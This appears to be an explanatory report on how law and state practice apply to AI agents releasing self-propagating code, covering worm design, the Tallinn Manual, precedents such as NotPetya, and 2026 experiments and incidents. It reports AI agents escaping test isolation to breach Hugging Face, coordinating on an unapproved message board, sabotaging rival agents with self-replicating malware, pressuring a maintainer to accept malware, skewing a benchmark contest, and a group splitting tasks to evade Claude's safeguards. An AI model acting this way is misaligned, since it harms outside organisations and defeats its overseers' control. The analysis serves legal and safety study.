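# Legal and normative limits on AI agents releasing self-propagating code

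## What is self-propagating code, and which bodies of law can reach it?

Self-propagating code, commonly called a worm, is software that copies itself to other computers without a person directing each copy. Worms first drew wide attention in 1988, and the law that limits them developed around human actors, either a government that orders an operation or a programmer who writes and releases a program. AI agents, systems that can write and run software with little supervision, don't fit this model well because an agent can produce a worm, release it and choose where it goes next. Whether the existing rules are adequate depends on what the code does, who started it, and which body of law binds that person, company or state.

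### Worms and payloads

Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, define a worm as a program that spreads itself across a network by exploiting flaws in widely used services. It has to find another machine, for example by probing random addresses or reading the contacts stored on the computer it already occupies, then transfer a copy of itself and get that copy running. Some worms wait for a user to open a file, while the fastest worms exploit a program that is always running and need no user action. A virus infects files that don't move on their own, so it depends on users to spread it, though Weaver and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp.

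A payload is whatever the code does on an infected machine apart from spreading. Code Red II, for example, opened a back door that let anyone with a web browser run commands on the victim's computer. Other payloads send spam or flood a website with traffic. The payload is separate from the spreading code, so a bug in the payload does not usually stop a worm, whereas a bug in the spreading code usually does. Weaver and colleagues found that having no payload, or one that did not work, was by far the most common case.

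A worm with no payload can still do harm. Slammer, which appeared in January 2003, fitted into a single network packet and carried nothing to steal or destroy data. Each infected machine sent out new copies about as fast as its connection allowed, and the damage came from the traffic and the load on machines. So a person who releases a worm with no payload as a test or demonstration cannot assume that it is harmless, and a legal rule that depends on expected harm has to account for the spreading itself.

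Self-propagating code can also spread so fast that people have very little time to notice a mistake and recall the code. The first Code Red worm compromised about 360,000 machines and took roughly twelve hours to saturate the network. Weaver and colleagues estimated that a faster method of probing would have cut that to under fifteen minutes.

### Fixed code and code that a model steers

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans, uses tools and acts in repeated steps towards a goal with little human direction. A simple chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent fixing a server fault may log in, read the error messages, write a repair, run it, check the result and try again. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Partnership on AI article published by Just Security, singles out "action-taking" agents, which connect to outside systems and write and execute code, and lists building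 "agentic malware" among their possible misuses.

An agent may write and release an ordinary worm, which then behaves like any other. Every choice in such fixed code is made before release, including which flaw to exploit, how to look for targets and when to stop. The program can still react to what it meets, but only in ways written in advance. For example, CRClean, an "anti-worm" that never went into circulation, was designed to wait for a probe from Code Red II, attack the machine that sent it, remove Code Red II and install itself instead. Adding a new way to break in requires new code. An attacker made the Slapper worm by inserting a new exploit into the source code of an older worm, Scalper. An analyst who captures a copy of a fixed worm can, with enough work, establish what it will do elsewhere.

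A worm can also use a model to choose its next step as it spreads. On each machine, it collects information about its surroundings and sends this to the model, which returns a step such as trying a certain password, copying the worm to one server or skipping another. The code need not have contained that step when it was released. The model can travel with the worm if the infected machines have enough computing power to run it. It can also run on a remote server, whose operator could cut off the worm's access to the model.

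Using a model to steer a worm can make its release easier to defend legally in one respect and harder in another. A worm that probes addresses at random cannot tell a hospital from a barracks, but a model that reads the files on a machine might be able to, and might then follow an instruction to spare the hospital. However, nobody, including the person who released it, can list in advance everything a model-steered worm will do.

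### Three kinds of release

The law treats a release very differently depending on who wanted it. In a state-directed release, a state's forces or services deploy an agent that releases self-propagating code. Suppose two countries are at war and a military cyber unit tells an agent to disable the enemy army's fuel supply. The agent writes a worm that spreads through the fuel depots' computers and shuts down the pumps.

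In a user-directed release, the agent acts for a private person or group. For example, an extortion gang might rent an agent and tell it to lock the files of as many dental practices as it can reach, and the agent might decide that a worm is the quickest way.

In an unprompted release, an agent releases self-propagating code that nobody asked for while doing another task. For example, a logistics company might ask an agent to install an urgent update on 4,000 warehouse terminals, many of which do not respond to the normal update tool. The agent might then write a script that uses stored passwords to copy itself from terminal to terminal. The script could cross a shared connection into a customer's network and keep spreading there.

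These situations can overlap. If a military unit tells an agent only to map a foreign network and the agent releases a worm to do the mapping, a state has deployed the agent, but no official decided to use a worm.

### The bodies of law and whom they bind

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, limits how parties fight. It applies only once an armed conflict exists, and it binds states, organised armed groups and the individuals who fight for them. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines an attack as any act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. As the law professor Rain Liivoja explains in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), an attack must satisfy distinction (aim only at military objectives and combatants), proportionality (no civilian harm that is excessive for the military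 advantage expected) and certain duties of precaution. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it is still subject to customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise when states follow a practice because they accept it as legally binding. Many of the Protocol's rules are also customary law.

In peacetime, international law forbids a state to use force against another, violate its sovereignty or coerce it in its own affairs. States arguably also have a duty of due diligence, which requires them to take reasonable steps against serious harm to other states arising from their territory. Just Security extends this duty to harm from AI agents, whether through malfunction or misuse. The thresholds for breaching these rules are unsettled. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tallinn Workshops on International Law and Cyber Operations* (2023) records a discussion in which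 some participants considered any malicious remote access a breach of sovereignty, while others required a loss of function or some effect on the victim's territory. One participant thought it unclear how the law treats malware that has been installed but not activated, which would include a worm lying dormant on ten thousand foreign computers. All of these duties fall on states. At the international level, companies have only voluntary guidance, such as the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

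In international law, the rules of state responsibility determine when conduct counts as a state's own, which is called legal attribution, and what the state owes for a breach, which is to stop and to repair the harm. Factual attribution means finding out which machine, person or organisation was behind an operation. When a state directs a release, the officers who deploy the AI agent act for the state, so their decision to deploy it is the state's conduct. According to Just Security, the actions of AI agents "are not directly attributable to a state". That is right in the sense that an agent is not an official, but it would be too broad if applied to state-directed releases.

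Domestic criminal law applies to individuals, and in many countries to companies, within the reach of a country's courts. Most countries punish people who break into computers or damage data without permission, and the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (2001) requires its parties to make such acts crimes when they are intentional. That description easily covers a member of the extortion gang, but it does not obviously cover the warehouse manager who asked for a software update.

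Under civil liability, a person or company that suffers loss can sue whoever caused it for compensation. They usually have to show negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Strict liability, which makers of defective products often face, needs no proof of fault. Possible defendants include the user of an agent, the company that deployed it and the developer that trained the model. Foreign states are much harder to sue because immunity often protects them in other countries' courts.

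AI regulation places duties on companies before anything has gone wrong. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. It exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so it does little to prevent a state-directed release. UNESCO, the OECD and the G7 have issued international AI principles, but none are binding.

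An AI agent is not a legal person under any of these bodies of law, which means it cannot hold rights and duties as a human being or a company can. A court cannot fine an agent or order it to pay damages, and an agent cannot break a treaty. Every rule has to apply to a human being, a company or a state that made, deployed, instructed or failed to restrain the agent. A state or user who directs a release wants some result, but when an agent acts unprompted, the law has to turn to people who might have foreseen the release and prevented it. This is difficult because state responsibility, as Just Security points out, usually arises for foreseeable harms, and an agent's actions may be unpredictable.

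### The Tallinn Manual

Very few treaties deal directly with cyber operations, and states keep most of what they do in this field secret. Lawyers therefore rely heavily on the Tallinn Manual, a restatement by independent experts of how existing international law applies. In 2009 the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training institution in Tallinn, invited legal practitioners, academics and technical specialists to write it under the direction of Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College. The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, 2013) lists the Stuxnet worm, aimed at Iranian nuclear facilities in 2010, among the events that focused governments on the subject, along with the cyber operations against Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008.

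That first edition has 95 rules and covers only armed conflict and the use of force. The second, *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* (2017), adds peacetime law and has 154 rules, according to its publisher, Cambridge University Press. A new group of experts wrote the peacetime part. The original experts, who had drafted most of the armed conflict rules between 2010 and 2012, approved the changes to those rules. The book describes the law as it stood in June 2016, well before today's AI agents. Schmitt makes clear in the manual that it leaves out domestic law and international criminal law, so it is of little help on who can be prosecuted or who pays.

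Each rule is a short statement that all the experts in the relevant group accepted as existing law. The rules are broad because everyone had to agree on them. One affirms that a state has sovereign authority over cyber infrastructure on its territory, which Schmitt, writing in Just Security when the second edition came out, called "hardly a normative epiphany". The substance is in the commentary beneath each rule, which gives the rule's legal basis, its meaning in practice and the experts' disagreements. All the experts agreed, for instance, that cyber attacks on civilians are unlawful, but they differed over which operations count as attacks.

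The commentary uses fixed terms for such differences. "Split" means the experts were divided roughly equally, while in other cases there was a clear majority and minority. "A few" means one or two people. If the experts "acknowledge" a view, none of them held it but they thought it reasonable, and it usually came from a state. On some points they record that the law is unsettled. Schmitt advised scepticism in Just Security about any claim that the Manual takes a particular position, because positions outside the rules and the undisputed commentary belong to only some of the participants, or to none.

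The Manual is not legally binding. The experts who wrote it acted in a personal capacity, and CCDCOE states that the book does not represent its views or those of NATO or any country. States commented on drafts of the second edition. The Dutch foreign ministry brought together delegations from more than fifty states and international organisations, and the experts rewrote part of a chapter after an American official spotted a basic error. But the experts held that only states make international law and interpret it authoritatively. If a Tallinn rule accurately describes customary law, states must obey the custom, and the rule is only evidence of it.

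States' own declarations therefore carry more weight, but Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states with a published position on international law in cyberspace. Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute article, considers the exact legal significance of these positions unsettled, but argues that at a minimum they help to interpret treaties and are evidence of what states accept as law. Liivoja also thinks broad treaty reform in IHL is unrealistic for now, which leaves national positions, legislation and military guidance as the main ways for the law to develop.

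The 2017 edition is still current, but a third is in preparation. When the CCDCOE invited Schmitt to direct the work again, Schmitt argued in a statement reproduced by the University of Reading that a revision was necessary because states were taking their own positions on how the law applies. According to the plan in the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs compendium of February 2022, the editors would consult states in 2024 and 2025, finish the manuscript in 2026 and publish in 2027. The plan describes the result as "academic work, not law" and mentions possible additions on trade, investment and the environment. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025) reports a contribution on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and Just Security's profile *Marko Milanovic* lists Milanovic, a professor of international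 law at Reading, as co-general editor of the "ongoing" project.

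## What have AI agents done with self-spreading code so far?

In 2026 researchers built a worm steered by an AI model and watched it spread through a closed network. In a separate experiment, agents given an ordinary programming task wrote self-replicating malware without being asked. Agents also broke into other organisations' computers that summer, but the published accounts of those intrusions describe no code that copied itself from machine to machine.

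### A worm that adapts to each machine

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that uses an AI model to choose its next step. The model was open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, and it fitted on a single high-end GPU, the type of chip that runs AI models. The researchers tested the worm on an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, which stood in for servers, workstations and small connected devices. They planted at least one security weakness on every machine. In each of 15 runs, they released the worm from a single computer and left it alone for seven days.

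On average the worm gained administrator rights on 23.1 of the 33 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or about 62% of the network. Copies made further copies, for about five generations on average and seven at most. The agent identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts but managed to exploit it in only 44%, usually because it had written faulty code. The worm spread anyway because its copies kept retrying machines where earlier attempts had failed.

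Guan and colleagues also set up three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The agent had access to the published advisories and took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Owners can stop a worm that has a fixed set of exploits by patching the flaws it uses, but this one can exploit flaws discovered after it started. It also changed its own code after a failure several times, so the researchers put their containment measures outside the machines it could reach.

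The worm ran its model on computers it had captured, so no outside supplier could cut off its access. It also didn't depend on any single machine, since surviving copies could keep running and reinfect cleaned machines.

The researchers made the worm's task easier in some ways. In the main runs, the model ran on a shared pool of GPUs that they supplied. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured GPU in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The researchers also gave the agent purpose-built tools for copying itself, because it made too many mistakes without them. But they left out anything that would help it hide.

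These results bear on state-directed and user-directed releases. They are not evidence that an agent would produce a worm unasked.

### Copying a model to another computer

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, set agents a narrower task. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an agent had to break into another computer and start a working copy of a model there, with the same instructions. The copy could then do the same to a new target. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Among open-weight Qwen models, a small one succeeded in 33% of attempts and a much larger one in only 6% to 19%.

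According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the success rate rose within 12 months from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from zero to 33% for OpenAI's.

In the runs behind the 81%, Claude installed Qwen rather than a copy of itself. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that agents running on commercial models have no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The model that starts a chain of copies may therefore come from a different developer than the model that continues it, which would make it harder to find a developer to hold responsible. The article also notes that Palisade's researchers told the agents to replicate, so the study tested whether they could, not whether they were inclined to. Like the worm experiment, it mainly concerns directed releases.

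Earlier tests were more reassuring. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested seven leading models on its RepliBench benchmark, which splits replication into component tasks. None could do them all. The models were good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to install themselves on it and keep their access. The institute also cautioned that a model able to do every task might still fail to replicate itself from start to finish.

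Researchers at Fudan University in China reported that models could already replicate themselves. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Have Frontier AI Systems Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line?*, accepts that the Fudan system copied its weights and supporting software to another file system and adapted when it hit errors. But the system did not meet the stricter threshold for autonomous replication set by METR, which evaluates AI models. Instructions can also spread between agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack in which a piece of text makes each AI agent that receives it pass it on to another.

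### Malware that nobody asked for

Evidence on unprompted releases comes mainly from *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a set of experiments Anthropic published on 13 August 2026. In one experiment, researchers assigned three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). All three ran the same Claude model. Each had its own virtual machine, and the program was on a fourth. None of the agents knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times for each model it tested and watched each run for four hours.

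The tasks were incompatible, so each agent found others interfering with its work. Agents running on every model soon treated the interference as deliberate and began to sabotage their rivals. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly searched for competing programs and shut them down, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. Nobody had told them to attack, and no outside hacker was involved.

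Anthropic describes the result as "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware", but it does not say how many runs included code that copied itself, and its examples are mostly of sabotage on the shared machine. It also does not report that any copy spread beyond the four machines in the experiment. The study is therefore strong evidence that agents in conflict will write malicious code unasked, but weaker evidence that they will write a worm in the usual sense.

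The models differed greatly in how the conflicts ended. Anthropic counted a run as a truce if all three agents agreed to a resolution, as force if one agent locked the others out, and as passivity if all but one gave up. Mythos 5, the most capable model in the study, reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. *Notes on Patterns and Problems in Emerging Multiagent Systems*, a LessWrong post with results read off Anthropic's chart, ranks Sonnet 5 second for truces, ahead of Opus 4.8 and an earlier Mythos model.

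The 98% figure measures only how the conflicts ended. In some of the Mythos runs, an agent first locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce, and Anthropic counted the run as a truce. If a worm had escaped before the truce, the truce would not have undone its release. Anthropic concluded that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and "can take forceful actions more quickly".

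In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents removed their malicious code, explained why they had come into conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", meaning a background program it had disguised. This contradicts a security executive quoted in TechRadar's *Why are 'paranoid' Claude agents launching a turf war*, who said the agents did not report their malicious actions to their operators afterwards. The executive also said, more fairly, that a human developer in the same position would have sent a colleague a message.

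Agents that agree to a truce may also stop doing what their users want. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest over which language performed best. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and the two losing agents then abandoned their assignments. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a post on the blog yage.ai, points out that two of the three users did not get what they had asked for.

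The same post gives good reasons not to treat these figures as accident rates. Researchers chose the conflicting tasks and gave the agents administrator rights, two conditions that rarely occur together in normal use. They tested only Claude models and released no code or formal paper. Anthropic said that behaviour in a real deployment had inspired the experiment, but gave no details. Even so, this is the closest experimental match to the case of the logistics company whose agent writes a worm to install an update, because an ordinary task, wide access and an obstacle were enough for agents to produce malware.

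Another of Anthropic's experiments shows that agents can do damage without hostility. Agents managing jobs on a system with limited capacity flooded it with requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million, and the system accepted only 117 jobs. The Slammer worm also did its harm through traffic alone. Anthropic says such failures happen partly because agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices. In another test, 18 of 30 agents gave a piece of work the same name. If one agent decides that a self-copying script is the best way round an obstacle, others facing that obstacle may well decide the same.

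### Intrusions during security tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the tests on machines that it intended to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them solve their test tasks. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running without its usual safeguards.

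The two companies saw different halves of these events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out before anyone had identified the attacker. The company later published a technical timeline, which Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, summarises. Together the accounts give this sequence:

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in OpenAI's training runs reach the internet without permission | OpenAI |
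| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a security test but advise that the test need not stop | OpenAI |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, takes it offline, and resumes security tests on 7 July | OpenAI |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI |
| 9 July | The first action that Hugging Face could recover takes place | Dubach |
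| 11 July | Agents enter the systems that run Hugging Face's live service | OpenAI; Dubach |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access | Dubach |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and says that it has reported it to the police | Hugging Face |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests | OpenAI |
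| 20 July | The companies compare stolen credentials and connect the two investigations | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | OpenAI |

The accounts agree on when the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems, and their remaining differences are small. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) relays an earlier version of OpenAI's timeline that dates the first contact to 16 July, while the later technical report dates it to 17 July. Hugging Face's timeline records the agents running a command with full administrator rights on an outside machine at 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's first confirmed case of such access is at 11:34 that day, though the two entries may refer to different events.

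Hugging Face's daily totals for the intrusion add up to 17,613 actions by the agents. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or published software.

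The incident did not involve a worm. The agents put a small control program on Hugging Face's machines so that they could send it commands, but neither company describes that program spreading by itself. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the tests. Switching off one company's machines would not have stopped the worm that Guan and colleagues built.

Techniques and passwords did spread from agent to agent. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a multi-day hack that agents coordinated on an unapproved shared "message board". Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that some agents justified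 carrying on by pointing out that their peers were doing it.

The incident is closest to an unprompted release, since nobody at OpenAI asked for an attack on Hugging Face. It is an imperfect example because OpenAI had told the agents to exploit security flaws, had weakened their safeguards and had already seen agents take over one of its internal services. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. A logistics company that asks for a software update has far less warning. Hugging Face's chief executive strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", as quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

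Other developers' models have behaved in similar ways. TechRadar reports that one of Anthropic's models left a testing environment and breached several outside organisations. Anderson recounts that in early August the UK AI Security Institute announced that Mythos 5 had attempted a real supply-chain attack during security testing, in which malicious code is put into software that other people will install. The agents pressured an open-source project's volunteer maintainer to accept malware, and they used public code repositories to coordinate across separate tests. Malware in a popular project could reach a great many computers, but only because people install the project, so this was not a worm either. Like the OpenAI incident, these cases are relevant to unprompted releases, though the agents were again being tested.

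An earlier case involved deliberate misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude in an espionage campaign. Anderson explains that the group got round Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces and giving them to different agents. The agents again carried out an intrusion rather than releasing a worm, but the case is relevant to releases directed by users, or by a state if a government was behind the group.

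### Objections to the evidence

Sceptics quoted by Live Science object that Palisade's targets were vulnerable by design. Guan and colleagues also built their network so that every machine had a vulnerability. They reply that they drew the flaws from standard catalogues of weaknesses that real attackers use. They also point out that the WannaCry and NotPetya worms caused worldwide disruption in 2017 through a flaw for which a patch had existed for months. The Hugging Face intrusion is a better answer to the objection, because that company's live systems were not built to be broken into. But the agents there did not have to replicate, and their main model was not available to the public. The objection therefore still applies to the rates of spread, because a figure of 62% in a network where every machine is vulnerable does not predict how far a worm would get in a real company.

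Size is a more practical obstacle. A capable model is a very large file, which takes time to move and attracts attention, and most computers could not run it. Guan and colleagues avoided much of this problem by putting the model only on machines with a suitable GPU. Copies of the worm on the other 28 machines in their network sent queries to infected machines that had one. A worm of this design still has to take over a machine with a GPU or rely on the attacker's own, so a network without GPUs would be harder to overrun. Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic raised a broader possibility in October 2026, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

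A worm that moves large files and constantly queries a model should also be easy for security staff to spot. The laboratory results do not show whether this is true, because the worm Guan and colleagues built made no attempt to hide. The evidence from the July incident is mixed. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of AI-based monitoring and shut the agents out about two days after they entered its live systems. OpenAI's monitoring also raised an alert, on 27 June, but the staff who investigated let the test continue. Monitoring limits the damage only if someone acts on it in time, and the agents took less than 13 hours to gain control of much of what they were after.

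Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes a sceptic who, in May 2026, knew of no case of an AI model replicating in this way "in the wild". None of the intrusions disclosed that summer involved a worm, so they are not counterexamples.

Some of the sceptics in Live Science worry more about criminals using AI than about models that spread on their own initiative. This concern is a reason to take user-directed releases more seriously, but it does not justify dismissing the experiments, since a criminal who wants a worm needs only an agent that can write one when told to.

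## How have states responded to earlier worms?

None of the AI incidents disclosed in 2026 involved a worm, so no government has had to take a public position on one steered by an AI model. The nearest precedents are three worms with fixed code that governments or journalists have linked to states: Stuxnet (2010), WannaCry (2017) and NotPetya (2017). Governments said almost nothing about Stuxnet. Several states publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, and sanctions and criminal charges followed, but the accusing states did not identify a specific rule of international law that either attack had broken.

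### Stuxnet

Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in June 2010. The worm targeted the equipment controlling the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. It spread through USB sticks and local networks, but its payload activated only on a particular arrangement of industrial controllers, so on most machines the worm only copied itself. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), by Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of the security company Symantec, reports about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran and the rest in more than 150 countries.

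Stuxnet did its serious damage at Natanz. In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that the worm might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges there. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, admitted only that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. In June 2012 David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* that the United States and Israel had built the worm together. Neither government has officially acknowledged this.

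Iranian officials blamed the United States and Israel for Stuxnet, but Iran did not bring a case before an international court or formally claim a right to defend itself. Some of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought the damage to the centrifuges was enough to make Stuxnet an armed attack, the threshold at which a state may respond with force. Iran may have avoided a legal claim because it would have meant revealing how much damage the worm had done and drawing more attention to the Natanz enrichment plant. The lack of a claim is therefore weak evidence that Iran thought the operation lawful.

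### WannaCry

WannaCry, which had no particular target, began spreading through a flaw in Windows on 12 May 2017. It locked the files on each machine it infected and demanded about $300 in bitcoin to release them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the exploit it used had been stolen from the US National Security Agency. The worm slowed within hours because a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address that each new copy tried to contact before doing anything else. Copies that reached the address shut themselves down.

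WannaCry reached about 150 countries and, according to the White House, hundreds of thousands of computers. The best-documented damage is to England's National Health Service. The National Audit Office found in October 2017 that the worm had disrupted at least 81 of 236 health trusts, and estimated that they had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The Department of Health later put the cost at £92 million. Estimates of the global cost run into billions of dollars, but they rest on modelling by insurers and security firms.

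A British minister, Ben Wallace, blamed North Korea for the WannaCry worm in October 2017. The United States did the same in December, with support from Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan. North Korea denied responsibility. In September 2018 the US Justice Department announced charges against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, and the Treasury imposed sanctions on Park and the company that employed him. The European Union sanctioned the same company in July 2020, as part of its first sanctions over cyber operations.

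### NotPetya

NotPetya targeted Ukraine. On 27 June 2017 the attackers released it through a software update for M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used to file taxes. It displayed a ransom note, but victims who paid had no working way to recover their files. It spread by exploiting the same Windows flaw as WannaCry and by stealing passwords, which let it infect patched computers too. It reached other countries through the networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. Microsoft found infections in Ukraine and 64 other countries, and victims included the Russian oil company Rosneft.

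The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage is $10 billion, from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, the president's former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Andy Greenberg for *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018). Bossert described that total as rough. Greenberg's figures for individual companies are firmer. They include $870 million for the drug maker Merck, which later fought its insurers in court over the losses, and about $300 million for the shipping company Maersk.

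Ukraine's security service accused its Russian counterparts of involvement on 1 July 2017, within days of the NotPetya outbreak. Western governments waited almost eight months, until 15 February 2018, when Britain accused Russia and the United States did the same a few hours later (Radio Farda, 2018). Segal (2018), in *Cyber Week in Review*, lists Australia, New Zealand, Canada and Denmark as the other accusers that week. Russia denied involvement.

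The White House promised "international consequences" for NotPetya. When reporters asked what these would be, an official said, "We are not going to forecast our moves", according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018). In March 2018 the US Treasury cited NotPetya when it announced sanctions on Russian intelligence services. The European Union sanctioned a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, in July 2020. That October, the US Justice Department announced charges against six GRU officers.

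Such public accusations were then fairly new. According to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), President Obama had attributed only three cyber campaigns to foreign actors, and such attributions were politically risky because they seemed to demand a response. The Trump administration had nearly matched Obama's total in about a year.

### What the accusers said about the law

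The accusers used strong language, some of which resembles legal language. The main American and British statements compare as follows.

| Statement | Words for the worm's release | Mention of international law |
|---|---|---|
| United States on WannaCry, December 2017 | "indiscriminately reckless" | No rule named |
| Britain on WannaCry, December 2017 | "indiscriminate use" | International law "applies online as it does offline" |
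| United States on NotPetya, February 2018 | "reckless and indiscriminate" | No rule named |
| Britain on NotPetya, February 2018 | "reckless release" | "continued disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty" |

Canada also condemned the use of NotPetya to attack "indiscriminately", while New Zealand called this sort of activity "reckless and malicious".

"Indiscriminate" has a precise meaning in international humanitarian law (IHL). An attack is indiscriminate if the attackers do not or cannot direct it at a military target, or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. But IHL applies only in armed conflict, and nobody suggested that WannaCry was part of one. Those who called WannaCry indiscriminate probably meant the word in its everyday sense, that it hit people at random.

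This explanation works less well for NotPetya. In a statement quoted by Government Executive, the White House called the worm part of the Kremlin's effort to destabilise Ukraine and evidence of Russia's involvement in "the ongoing conflict". The United States came very close to invoking the law of armed conflict but did not.

Britain came closest to naming a rule when it referred to Ukrainian sovereignty. But three months later its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said in a speech that the general principle of sovereignty does not create a separate rule against cyber operations. On that view, disregarding Ukraine's sovereignty would not in itself break international law. In October 2018 Britain accused the GRU of a group of operations, including the BadRabbit worm of 2017, and called them a "flagrant violation of international law", but again did not say which rule they had broken.

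The sanctions and prosecutions that followed earlier worms did not depend on finding that a state had broken international law. American prosecutors relied on domestic offences such as computer fraud. A Justice Department official accused Russia of "wantonly causing unprecedented collateral damage", which sounds like an argument about proportionality, but the charges did not depend on international humanitarian law. Under the European Union's sanctions rules, listing a person or organisation is different from holding a foreign state responsible.

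States have practical reasons for this restraint. When a government names the rule an operation broke, other governments can cite that rule against its own operations, which is a real concern for the United States if Sanger's account of Stuxnet is right. A precise legal accusation also invites demands for evidence that intelligence agencies want to keep secret. Calling an operation "reckless" carries much less of either risk.

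### How far states rely on the Tallinn Manual

Efrony and Shany (2018), in *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, investigated whether states used the Tallinn Manual when they responded to real cyber operations. They studied eleven operations that took place after the first edition came out in 2013, including WannaCry and NotPetya but not Stuxnet, which was earlier. For each case they described the known facts and the public reactions, and considered whether states had acted as though the Manual's rules applied.

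Efrony and Shany concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the Tallinn Manual's rules. Some governments were much more interested than others in clarifying the law. Victim states and suspected attackers often avoided saying what had happened or how the law classified it, which Efrony and Shany call a policy of silence and ambiguity. States also tended to treat the legal framework as optional, and chose political or criminal-law responses when these suited them better. Efrony and Shany expected that the growing need for coordinated responses might make states more favourable to the Manual.

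The study covers only eleven cases, all of which became public, and a government may consult the Manual privately without mentioning it in a press statement. The study is therefore good evidence that states had not openly adopted the Manual by 2018, but it doesn't show how much their lawyers used it.

Some states have since drawn on the Manual openly. In its 2021 position paper, Germany cites the Manual's rules on proportionality and precautions to support its own reading of the law. Pakistan describes the Manual as useful guidance but considers key issues unsettled, including attribution and the threshold for an armed conflict, according to an extract from its 2023 position in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *International humanitarian law (jus in bello)*.

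### National positions published since

A position paper sets out how a state thinks international law applies to cyber operations in general, without accusing anyone. A few states published their views as early as 2012, but most did so after 2018. The UN General Assembly's *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021) gathered the views of states that had taken part in a UN expert group. According to a talk published by the Council of Europe, 35 states and two international organisations have published positions, while Khotcholava counts 37 states.

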